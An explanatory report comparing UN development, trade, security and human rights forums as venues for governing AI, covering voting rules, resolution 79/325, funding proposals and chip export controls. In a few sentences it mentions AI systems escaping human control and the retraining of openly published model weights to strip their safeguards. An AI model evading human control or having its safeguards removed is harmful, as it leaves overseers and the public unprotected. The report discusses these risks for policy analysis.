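# Development Forums and Security Forums in UN Governance of AI

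## The UN bodies that deal with AI and what each can decide

The United Nations (UN) has no single body in charge of artificial intelligence (AI). Several of its councils, committees and agencies work on the subject, and they define the problem differently. Development bodies worry that poorer countries lack access to the technology. Human rights bodies look at surveillance and discrimination, trade bodies at barriers to commerce, and the Security Council at threats to peace. Governments disagree about which of these bodies should lead, and some, the United States above all, doubt that the UN should govern AI at all.

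Each September, leaders and ministers from nearly every country speak in the General Assembly's general debate. In 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to a count by the Assembly's president in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations raised AI than raised climate change or human rights.

In this report, a forum is a body or process in which states discuss or decide an issue. Each forum has its own members, mandate and voting rule, which largely determine what it can do about AI. Much of the argument between forums concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It also concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of mass harm from AI, mainly through misuse for weapons or cyberattack, or through loss of human control.

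### The Security Council

Only the Security Council can order all member states to act. Under the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, the Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain, and the draft then passes if it has nine votes, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains.

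The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications with a country (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it may authorize military action (Article 42). Member states have agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25). The usual protection for a state's domestic affairs does not prevent enforcement under Chapter VII.

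To bind states on AI by this route, the Council would first have to find that some development or use of AI threatens the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, so the Council has wide discretion. The obstacle is the veto, because most developers of frontier models are American or Chinese companies and both governments hold one. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI and a related article on regional arrangements, so a permanent member can veto Chapter VII measures aimed at itself.

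Voting records understate how much the veto matters. States often hold back a draft because they expect a veto, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*, and this leaves little written record. Procedural decisions need only nine votes and cannot be vetoed, so the Council can discuss AI far more easily than it can legislate on it. AI came up in both the Council and the General Assembly during the high-level week of September 2026, which the Center on International Cooperation reviewed in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

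### The General Assembly and its committees

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but on most matters it can only recommend. The AI resolutions led by the United States in March 2024 and by China that July were both non-binding, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reported. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself, where it approves the budget, divides the cost among the members and sets up new bodies. It can also adopt the text of a treaty, which then binds the states that ratify it.

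The General Assembly's voting rule depends on the subject. The Charter requires two thirds of the members present and voting for "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security. Most other matters need a simple majority, and abstentions do not count as votes. The way a draft describes AI can therefore change how many votes it needs. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, where a simple majority is enough, approved a contested Russian draft on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That is 58 per cent of the votes cast for or against, which would not be enough if the Assembly applied the two-thirds rule for peace and security.

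In security matters, the Assembly must also refer to the Council any question that needs "action", and it may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks.

Much of the Assembly's drafting happens in committees on which every member state may sit. Three of them matter for AI:

- The First Committee covers disarmament and international security. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted one of its texts on the risks of building AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, one of the more than 60 items in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.
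- The Second Committee covers economic and financial questions. Its programme for the current session, which the United Nations' *Second Committee* coverage sets out, includes trade, poverty, illicit financial flows and digital technology for development.
- The Third Committee covers social, humanitarian and cultural questions, and human rights fall to it.

A committee's draft goes on to the full Assembly, where the same states vote again. Sponsors can also take a text straight to the full Assembly, as they did with the UN's main AI resolution, 79/325.

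### Councils, agencies and two outsiders

The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) has 54 members, which the Assembly elects for three-year terms. It decides by simple majority. It commissions studies, makes recommendations, prepares draft treaties for the Assembly and coordinates the work of the UN's agencies, but it cannot compel states.

The General Assembly created the Human Rights Council in 2006. The Council has 47 elected members and decides by majority. Its resolutions are not binding, but it can appoint independent experts and open inquiries into particular countries or practices.

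The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization, are specialized agencies, which are separate organizations with their own treaties, members and budgets, linked to the UN by agreement. The ITU allocates radio frequencies and develops technical standards, most of them voluntary. UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) are part of the UN itself and answer to the General Assembly. UNCTAD does research and hosts debate among governments on trade and development, and UNDP runs projects inside countries. Neither makes rules for AI companies or governments.

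More than 40 UN entities belong to a working group on AI, which the ITU and UNESCO co-lead. In the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), the group favoured a "networked approach" that builds on what UN bodies already do, as might be expected from a group made up of those bodies. The group coordinates officials, so it cannot settle disagreements among governments about which forum should lead.

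Two other forums recur in the debate. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose member states meet in Geneva and discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They decide by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is not a UN body, negotiate binding trade rules, also by consensus in practice. Those rules affect AI through digital services, intellectual property and goods such as chips.

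| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Legal force | Usual description of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 (5 permanent) | 9 votes, no veto | Can bind all states | Threat to peace |
| General Assembly | 193 | Majority; two thirds on important questions | Recommends | Any, according to the text |
| First Committee | 193 | Majority | Drafts for the Assembly | Weapons and military use |
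| Second Committee | 193 | Majority | Drafts for the Assembly | Unequal access |
| Third Committee | 193 | Majority | Drafts for the Assembly | Harm to rights |
| ECOSOC | 54 | Majority | Recommends | Uneven development |
| Human Rights Council | 47 | Majority | Recommends; opens inquiries | Violations of rights |
| ITU | Nearly all states | Mostly consensus | Mostly voluntary standards | Digital divide, incompatible systems |
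| UNESCO | Nearly all states | Majority; two thirds for conventions | Recommendations; treaties for states that ratify | Ethical and cultural harm |
| UNCTAD and UNDP | Nearly all states; 36-state board | Mostly consensus | Research, debate and projects | Countries left behind |
| CCW | States that joined the treaty | Consensus | Protocols bind states that accept them | Autonomous weapons |
| WTO | Over 160 | Consensus in practice | Binding trade rules | Barriers to trade |

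The UN forums with the widest membership mostly make recommendations. Only the Security Council can order states to act, and it has fifteen members, five of which hold a veto. None of these forums can bind every state to a rule without the consent of the states where frontier AI developers are based.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Until 2025 the UN had no standing body devoted specifically to AI. World leaders agreed to create two in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly established them on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, whose title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its record.

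One of the two is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). Its main job is to write a yearly report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The resolution gives the Panel no power to test models, inspect companies or demand data. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.

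That last step had less consensus behind it than the Panel's creation. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, The Republic reported. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, and some 70 states did not vote. A US diplomat called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The members also include two Chinese experts, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

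The resolution calls for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and security, and Bengio said at its release that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

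The other new body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days a year. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027. The Assembly gave it seven themes, which the United Nations has grouped into four clusters: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights. The resolution ties all seven themes, including those on safety, to two purposes: advancing the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and closing digital divides.

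The extent of the Dialogue's power to decide is open to interpretation. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a "non-negotiating format", yet they want it to produce a global roadmap with annexes that governments would negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. Under the more modest terms of the resolution, the co-chairs of each session write a summary, and those of the second session will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

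Funding also limits what both bodies can do. The Secretariat must support them from existing resources, and the Assembly has invited voluntary contributions, including from companies. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the arrangement "mostly powerless" for lack of funds and enforcement, but said the two bodies could still set agendas and build norms.

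### The limit to non-military matters

The opening paragraph of resolution 79/325 limits the resolution, and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, to "the non-military domain", the restriction that matters most for the contest between development and security forums.

Negotiators tightened this wording in successive drafts. An early draft that the United Nations published in June 2025 mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. In the version of 24 June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and does not cover military development or use. The version of 17 July also limited the work of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, and the Assembly adopted that wording in August.

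The Panel's remit excludes armed forces' use of AI, but its exact limits are less clear. The most capable models are general-purpose, so the same system can write software for a hospital or an army. Chatham House pointed out that the exclusion leaves the treatment of such dual-use technology unsettled. On an ordinary reading, a criminal group that used a commercial model to design a pathogen would not be using AI "for military purposes", and neither would a company that lost control of a system it was training. A good part of catastrophic risk would therefore stay within the Panel's remit. A government that wanted to exclude these risks could still argue the opposite, since no one has the job of ruling on the question.

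### Overlapping forums and how states use them

International relations scholars call an arrangement like this one a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor (2004) define the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They studied the rules on seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes, and found five separate sets, made in different places by different groups of states. These included the WTO's agreement on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity. The sets overlapped, and there was no agreed rule for which prevailed.

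The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the idea to AI and expected no single world body to emerge. It noted that small groups can move faster than universal ones and that different problems need different members, but it warned of gaps, duplication and weaker accountability. The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Charter obligations override those under other treaties, so AI governance lacks a hierarchy only as long as the Council issues no binding decision on it.

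When several forums deal with the same issue, governments can engage in forum shopping, which means choosing the forum whose members, mandate or rules make the outcome they want most likely. Raustiala and Victor expected this wherever forums overlap, and expected its extent to depend on who may join each forum and which other issues are tied to it. A state with a veto has reason to prefer the Security Council for anything it might want to block, while a large bloc of developing countries does better in forums where each state has one vote.

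Regime shifting is a longer-term strategy, in which a government moves an issue to another forum in order to change rules made in the first. *Regime Shifting* (Helfer, 2004) describes how developing countries did this with intellectual property. Dissatisfied with the WTO's rules, they and their allies took the subject to forums on biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose mandates suited them better. There they began to question the existing rules and develop new ones. AI has few binding global rules so far, so most of the manoeuvring over it is closer to forum shopping.

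Both tactics depend on framing, which means describing an issue as a certain kind of problem in a way that suggests who should handle it and how. For example, diplomats from a country that cannot buy advanced chips can present this as a development problem and go to the Second Committee, or as a trade barrier and go to the WTO. The government that restricts the chips can answer that they are a matter of national security and that neither forum should handle them. Raustiala and Victor complained that earlier research had paid little attention to how such descriptions shape the boundaries between institutions.

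They also expected negotiators to write "savings clauses", provisions that separate one forum's territory from another's. The non-military limit in resolution 79/325 serves a similar purpose for AI. It keeps the Panel and the Dialogue out of the territory of the First Committee, the CCW and the Security Council, but it leaves open which forum should deal with a civilian model that becomes dangerous enough to worry defence ministries.

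## The case for development and trade bodies: access comes first

Most governments have no frontier AI developer on their territory and do not expect one soon. When their ministers speak about AI at the UN, they mostly ask whether their farmers, hospitals and schools will be able to use it, what it will cost and who will set the terms. Many see exclusion as the main AI risk their countries face, so they want the UN's development bodies to lead.

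Supporters of development and trade bodies argue that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and skills that AI requires. The same countries write most of the international rules, and people who write rules tend to protect their own position. Everyone else buys the technology on terms they did not choose and lives with the consequences. Only a forum in which every state has a vote can correct this, they argue, and only if money and technology come with the rules.

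### Who holds the computing power, data and skills

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) has the fullest evidence of concentration. UNCTAD found that 100 companies accounted for 40 per cent of business-funded research and development worldwide in 2022. About half of the 100 had their headquarters in the United States. Around 13 per cent were Chinese, up from 2 per cent ten years earlier, and no other developing country had a company on the list.

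That figure covers every industry, including drugs and cars. Software and computer services made up only about a quarter of what the 100 companies spent, according to UNCTAD's *AI at the technology frontier* (2025), a chapter of the same report. The figure is therefore good evidence of who can afford large-scale research, but weaker evidence about AI.

UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), another chapter, gives similar evidence on AI itself. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation, in the third quarter of 2024. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two thirds of the cloud market, where a country without its own data centres has to rent computing power. Industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside the Defense Department spent $1.5 billion.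 A finance ministry in a poor country is even less able than those agencies to match industry's spending.

Data and skills tend to gather in the same places. A service with many users collects data that make it more valuable, which attracts more users and more data. Companies also keep much of what they learn to themselves. By UNCTAD's count, corporate researchers wrote only 3.8 per cent of academic papers on AI in 2023. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to work in industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 70 per cent in 2020. The least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, score low on both of UNCTAD's measures of skill, university education and the number of software developers.

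This would be worse than simply getting a new technology late because, according to UNCTAD, AI may erode the advantage of cheap labour, on which many poor countries have built their growth. UNCTAD cites estimates that AI could automate 33 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and augment another 27 per cent, helping those workers rather than replacing them. In low-income economies the figures are 18 and 8 per cent. A smaller share of jobs is therefore at stake in poor countries, but AI could automate more than twice as many of them as it could augment.

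These are forecasts, and UNCTAD acknowledges their limits. Most studies of AI and productivity look at early adopters in rich countries, and earlier technologies of this breadth took years or decades to have their full effect. Latecomers can also advance. China rose up the research rankings in ten years. On UNCTAD's index of readiness for new technologies, India and Brazil do much better than their incomes would predict, and Singapore ranks fifth. There is strong evidence of concentration but much weaker evidence that it is permanent, and the case for urgent UN action depends a good deal on whether it is.

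### Who writes the rules

UNCTAD also examined which countries took part in seven international AI initiatives between 2019 and 2024. These were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and of the G20; a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI; the G7's Hiroshima process; the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits; and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, while some 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

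UNCTAD took this count from a UN advisory body, and the result partly reflects which initiatives the body sampled. None of the seven initiatives is a UN one, and several are closed to most countries. Nearly all of the 118 could vote on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and on the General Assembly's AI resolutions, so UNCTAD overstated what its figures show when it elsewhere described the 118 as "absent from global AI governance discussions". The count still matters because governments that host frontier developers chose these smaller groups when they first sought agreement on handling frontier models.

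Absence could widen the gap in several ways. UNCTAD points out that many developing countries supply the minerals for AI hardware and the workers who label data and moderate content, yet the governments that negotiate AI rules may never address mining damage or working conditions in those jobs. Small countries also have less bargaining power, because a technology company has good reason to cooperate with a government that controls access to a large market and much less reason to accommodate theirs. They may also lack the officials to write and enforce their own rules. Rich countries' policies on data and intellectual property can also hold back research elsewhere.

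Mistakes made abroad also harm small countries. UNCTAD's example is the faulty security update that the American company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted businesses and public services around the world. Better representation might have given developing countries some say over how companies test such updates and who pays when one fails, though it would not have caught the error.

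A weakness in this argument is that UNCTAD presents the effect of absence from the seven initiatives as a risk but does not measure it. Nobody has shown that countries in the initiatives gained better access to AI than similar countries outside them. The initiatives are mostly statements of principle, and only the Council of Europe's convention is legally binding. A government that joined none of them could still buy as much computing power as it could afford.

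### Why a universal forum, and which one

Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, he writes that these governments have few illusions about the UN's efficiency but prefer it because it is the only platform where every country can take part. By his account, they have also spent years painfully trying to change tax and debt rules that creditors and rich countries had shaped without them, and they would rather be involved while the rules for AI are still unwritten.

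The legitimacy argument for development and trade bodies is a good one, but UN officials acknowledge that global agreement is hard to reach. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, who told an audience in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, said at the same gathering that binding global frameworks were out of reach in the current political climate.

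The UN's development bodies describe the problem somewhat differently. UNCTAD sees it as market power. It has proposed a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states split the cost of machines that none could easily afford alone. It also wants a technology transfer hub like the one the UN runs for climate technology, and published company assessments of AI systems, at first voluntary and later required under rules with penalties. UNDP focuses more on people than on markets. Its *Human Development Report 2025* asked whether AI would add to what people can do or replace them, and its staff assess how ready governments are to use the technology.

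The ITU puts internet access first. It estimates that 2.2 billion people are still offline, about a quarter of the world's population, while Secretary-General António Guterres puts the share at a third. In July 2026 it launched the AI for Good Global Commission to expand access and narrow digital divides. The commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the US nor the Chinese government takes part, and civil society groups complained in an open letter that they had no place on it. The ITU modelled the new body on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010. About a quarter of the world's population is still offline after fifteen years of that commission's advocacy, which suggests there are limits to what a voluntary body can achieve by persuasion.

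### Who would pay

Access to AI costs money whichever forum handles it. The UN uses "capacity-building" to mean helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of financing this help, and Guterres did so in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025).

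Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. A tier 0 country has unreliable electricity and internet connections, few usable datasets, hardly any experts and usually no national AI strategy. A tier 1 country has some basic computing equipment, often in a university, and a few pilot projects in fields such as health or farming. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. Private investors will fund the upper tiers, but the likely returns at the bottom are too low for the risk, so public or charitable money has to come first there.

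His main proposal was a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Each would get what he called a "minimum irreducible" capacity: enough skills, computing power, data and ready-made models to start adapting AI to local needs, together with a national strategy. Even $3 billion is less than 1 per cent of what industry spent on AI in 2021.

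Even so, it is hard to see where the money would come from. Under one idea in the United Nations proposal, technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. Guterres cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets for Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, but passengers have to pay it. A better precedent for scale is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. It releases money as countries meet agreed targets, and Guterres would like the AI fund to do the same. Other options include bonds that donors would repay over many years, and debt relief for governments that spend the savings on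 AI.

Other sponsors have announced much larger sums. A summit on AI in Africa agreed in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion in investment, mainly for Europe. Guterres observed that in several cases nobody had said clearly where the money would come from. He also calculated that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

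Progress on the UN's own fund has been slow. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, the official page that tracks the commitment, marks a first milestone as complete, but that milestone was the submission of Guterres' report. In late September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the report's date, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, still described the fund as "proposed". At the Geneva session of the Global Dialogue in July, the South Centre (2026), an organization of developing countries that advises them on policy, had asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. In a speech that month, reported in Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), Guterres said that hundreds of billions of dollars were flooding into AI while many developing countries received "just a trickle".

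This is a serious problem for the access-first case. Its supporters want development forums to lead because those forums can combine rules with resources, but so far the UN has held many meetings and produced very little of the money. Supporters can reply, with some justification, that the donors who have not paid are often the same governments that call the development forums ineffective.

### What developing countries said in September 2026

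Leaders of developing countries made versions of this case throughout the high-level week of September 2026. Some used nearly the same words, though they agreed on less than the wording suggests. "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide," said Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The next day, Tarique Rahman, prime minister of Bangladesh, told the General Assembly that he did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide.

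Rahman wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. Suminwa backed the Global Dialogue and the proposed fund, but she also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, of which her country is the world's largest producer. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also argued that Africa should process more of its minerals at home. Bangladesh has no comparable resource to offer, so it has to rely more on appeals to fairness.

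Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was mainly concerned with who decides. She said AI would affect every state, so the rules should be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, emphasized almost the opposite, defending "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and priorities. Common rules would presumably limit what each state can do alone, which is attractive to an island of fewer than 300,000 people that cannot build its own models. India has more reason to avoid those limits, since UNCTAD's readiness index ranks it third in the world for research, though 113th for skills.

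Nigeria went further in rejecting caution. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's address. He granted that people could use AI to wage war, but he objected to letting fear determine how countries approach it, and he listed what it could do for health care, education, farming and government. In the same speech, which Oduah (2026) reproduced in *Full Text*, Nigeria demanded at least two permanent seats for Africa on the Security Council. Nigeria's complaint is that Africa fills the Council's agenda but has no permanent place among those who decide, so the demand is hard to read as hostility to security forums as such.

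The most developed statement came from Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, in the Security Council itself, where Pakistan held an elected seat. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he called for guardrails, for human control at every stage of design and development, and for human limits on the speed and nature of future capabilities. But he also said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", arguing that a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. He said decisions about uncontrolled AI belonged in open forums with universal participation under the UN, not with "a handful of companies or capitals". Even so, Pakistan has hedged by becoming a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation,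 which China initiated.

Some governments outside the richest group don't want more rules. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that work with AI agents. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI soon. Jahangir and Hendrix compare these speeches, in which leaders variously wanted a treaty, a fund, a seat, freedom to act and no regulation. Most could agree that a small group of countries should not decide alone. That is enough to win votes on a general resolution in the Assembly, but it would not help them much in drafting actual rules.

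### The same gap as a trade problem

Trade officials tend to see AI policy as either helping or hindering cross-border trade in goods and services. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* estimates that AI could raise the value of world trade by nearly 40 per cent by 2040, but that poorer countries would gain much less unless they caught up in digital infrastructure and AI use. According to the report, quantitative restrictions on AI-related goods, such as bans, quotas and licensing requirements, rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024, and richer economies imposed most of them. A few low-income countries also still reserve the right to charge tariffs of up to 45 per cent on equipment they need for AI. They could cut these tariffs without waiting for any forum in New York or Geneva to act.

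Safety rules can also be obstacles to trade. If a government requires every medical device that contains AI to pass a test before sale, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade treats the requirement as a technical regulation. Governments may adopt such regulations for legitimate purposes, such as health, safety or national security, but must not restrict trade more than the purpose requires. They must normally base the regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and must notify other members of any draft that departs from those standards and could significantly affect trade. The price of a foreign audit can shut a small Kenyan manufacturer out of a market as effectively as a tariff, and the agreement asks members to take account of developing countries' needs when they write their rules.

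Two features of the agreement limit what developing countries can get from it. It covers goods, while most AI reaches users as an online service, and the WTO's rules on services are looser. It also gives weight to international standards, so it matters who drafts them. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to build a testing system on it, as Stokel-Walker reported. If trade lawyers came to accept a voluntary ITU standard as the relevant international one, a government that wanted stricter or different tests might have to justify them. A developing country without the engineers to take part in the drafting would have little influence over the benchmark, and its exporters might later be measured against it.

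Chip export controls cause more anger than any other trade issue. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, generally forbids governments from banning or capping exports. Governments that restrict chip exports rely on the exception in Article XXI, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and supplies for armed forces, or is taken during war or "other emergency in international relations". A separate clause permits actions a member takes to carry out its UN Charter obligations on peace and security, which would include obeying a Security Council order to control AI chips.

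The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and China complained to the WTO that December. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge. But in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel had held that panels may check whether an emergency really exists, though governments have wide latitude in deciding how to respond. A normal appeal is unlikely to settle the question, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The WTO is the only forum in this group with binding rules, and it cannot currently enforce them against a government that is determined to appeal.

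Chip export controls hold back some developing countries more than others. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including nearly every developing country. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. For a country at tier 0, without steady electricity or trained engineers, the price of the chips and of everything around them is a much bigger obstacle than the need for an American licence. The grievance over chip controls is strongest in middle-income countries that could pay for large data centres, and among governments that concluded from the 2025 rule that Washington could cut them off at short notice.

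Until recently, governments could direct that grievance at the United States and its allies. In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on a range of AI technologies. Beijing presents itself at the UN as the developing countries' partner on access. How widely it applies the final list will show how much access it will give them when its own security officials have a say.

### Does access without safety spread danger?

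People who worry most about catastrophic risk object to putting access first. In September 2026 the Scientific Panel released a brief on AI agents and the loss of human control, which *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) summarized as a warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. If that is right, and one careless developer or malicious user could cause such harm, then every additional holder of a very capable model adds to the risk, and the damage could spread beyond the country where it began. Access is also hard to take back. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The countries that most need help would usually have the fewest people able to notice that something had gone wrong.

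Advocates of access have a good answer to part of this, because most of the help they ask for is nowhere near the frontier. Guterres' fund would give a tier 0 country some basic computing power and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. That would not enable its government to build a system that escapes human control. The frontier developers are in a few rich or powerful countries, and a shortage of chips in Bangladesh would not prevent one of them from losing control of a model.

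They can also argue that capacity is part of safety. A regulator who has never worked with a model cannot judge a company's assurances about it, and Guterres listed better-informed lawmakers and officials among the main purposes of the minimum capacity. UNCTAD's disclosure scheme goes well beyond distributing technology, since it would in time include penalties for companies and could restrict the use of their systems. Development officials generally do not see access and safety as competing goals. The ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) pairs access to computing power with "robust risk assessments" in a single recommendation.

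The answer is weaker on open models. Both Guterres and UNCTAD recommend them, because a country that adapts one avoids licence fees and the high cost of training its own. But open models are improving along with the rest, and one may eventually be able to give real help to somebody who wants to make a weapon. UNCTAD suggests that trusted hubs could check the quality and security of open resources. Guterres' financing plan has no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to share. An access-first forum would need one, and its members would have to accept that the test might sometimes keep them from getting a model they wanted.

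Dar's position is the most careful attempt to reconcile the two concerns, but it raises a further problem. Pakistan would accept limits on the pace of frontier AI if a universal forum set them. Those forums can only recommend, so his condition, taken literally, would delay any limit until nearly every government agreed to it, including the United States. In the meantime, the companies he wants to restrain would continue as before.

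## The case for human rights bodies: protect people from present harms

Supporters of human rights bodies think governments can restrain AI without waiting for a new agreement. Nearly every state has already promised in treaties to respect privacy, equality, free expression and life, and those promises apply whatever tools a government uses. A police force that scans faces in a crowd must justify the intrusion as it would a phone tap, and so must a ministry that uses software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate.

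The main treaties are two covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, such as health and education. More than 170 states have joined each. Of the two countries that host most frontier developers, the United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second, though each has signed both. Both have ratified the convention against racial discrimination, so they share treaty commitments on equality but not on privacy, the right that AI surveillance threatens most directly.

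### What states and companies owe

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, assign different roles to governments and companies. States have a duty to avoid violating rights themselves and to protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through laws, supervision and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with any harm they contribute to, even where local law is lax. People who suffer harm must be able to get a remedy. The state's duty rests on binding treaties, while the company's responsibility is only a standard of conduct until national law makes it binding.

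Both are supposed to practise human rights due diligence, which means continually identifying, preventing and reducing risks to people and accounting for the results. It usually starts with an impact assessment, a study of who a system could harm and how badly. In June 2026 the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) applied this to governments' own use of AI. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wanted assessments to cover harm to whole groups and harm that accumulates. For example, a small error in scoring benefit claims may barely affect one family but can deprive a whole district of income.

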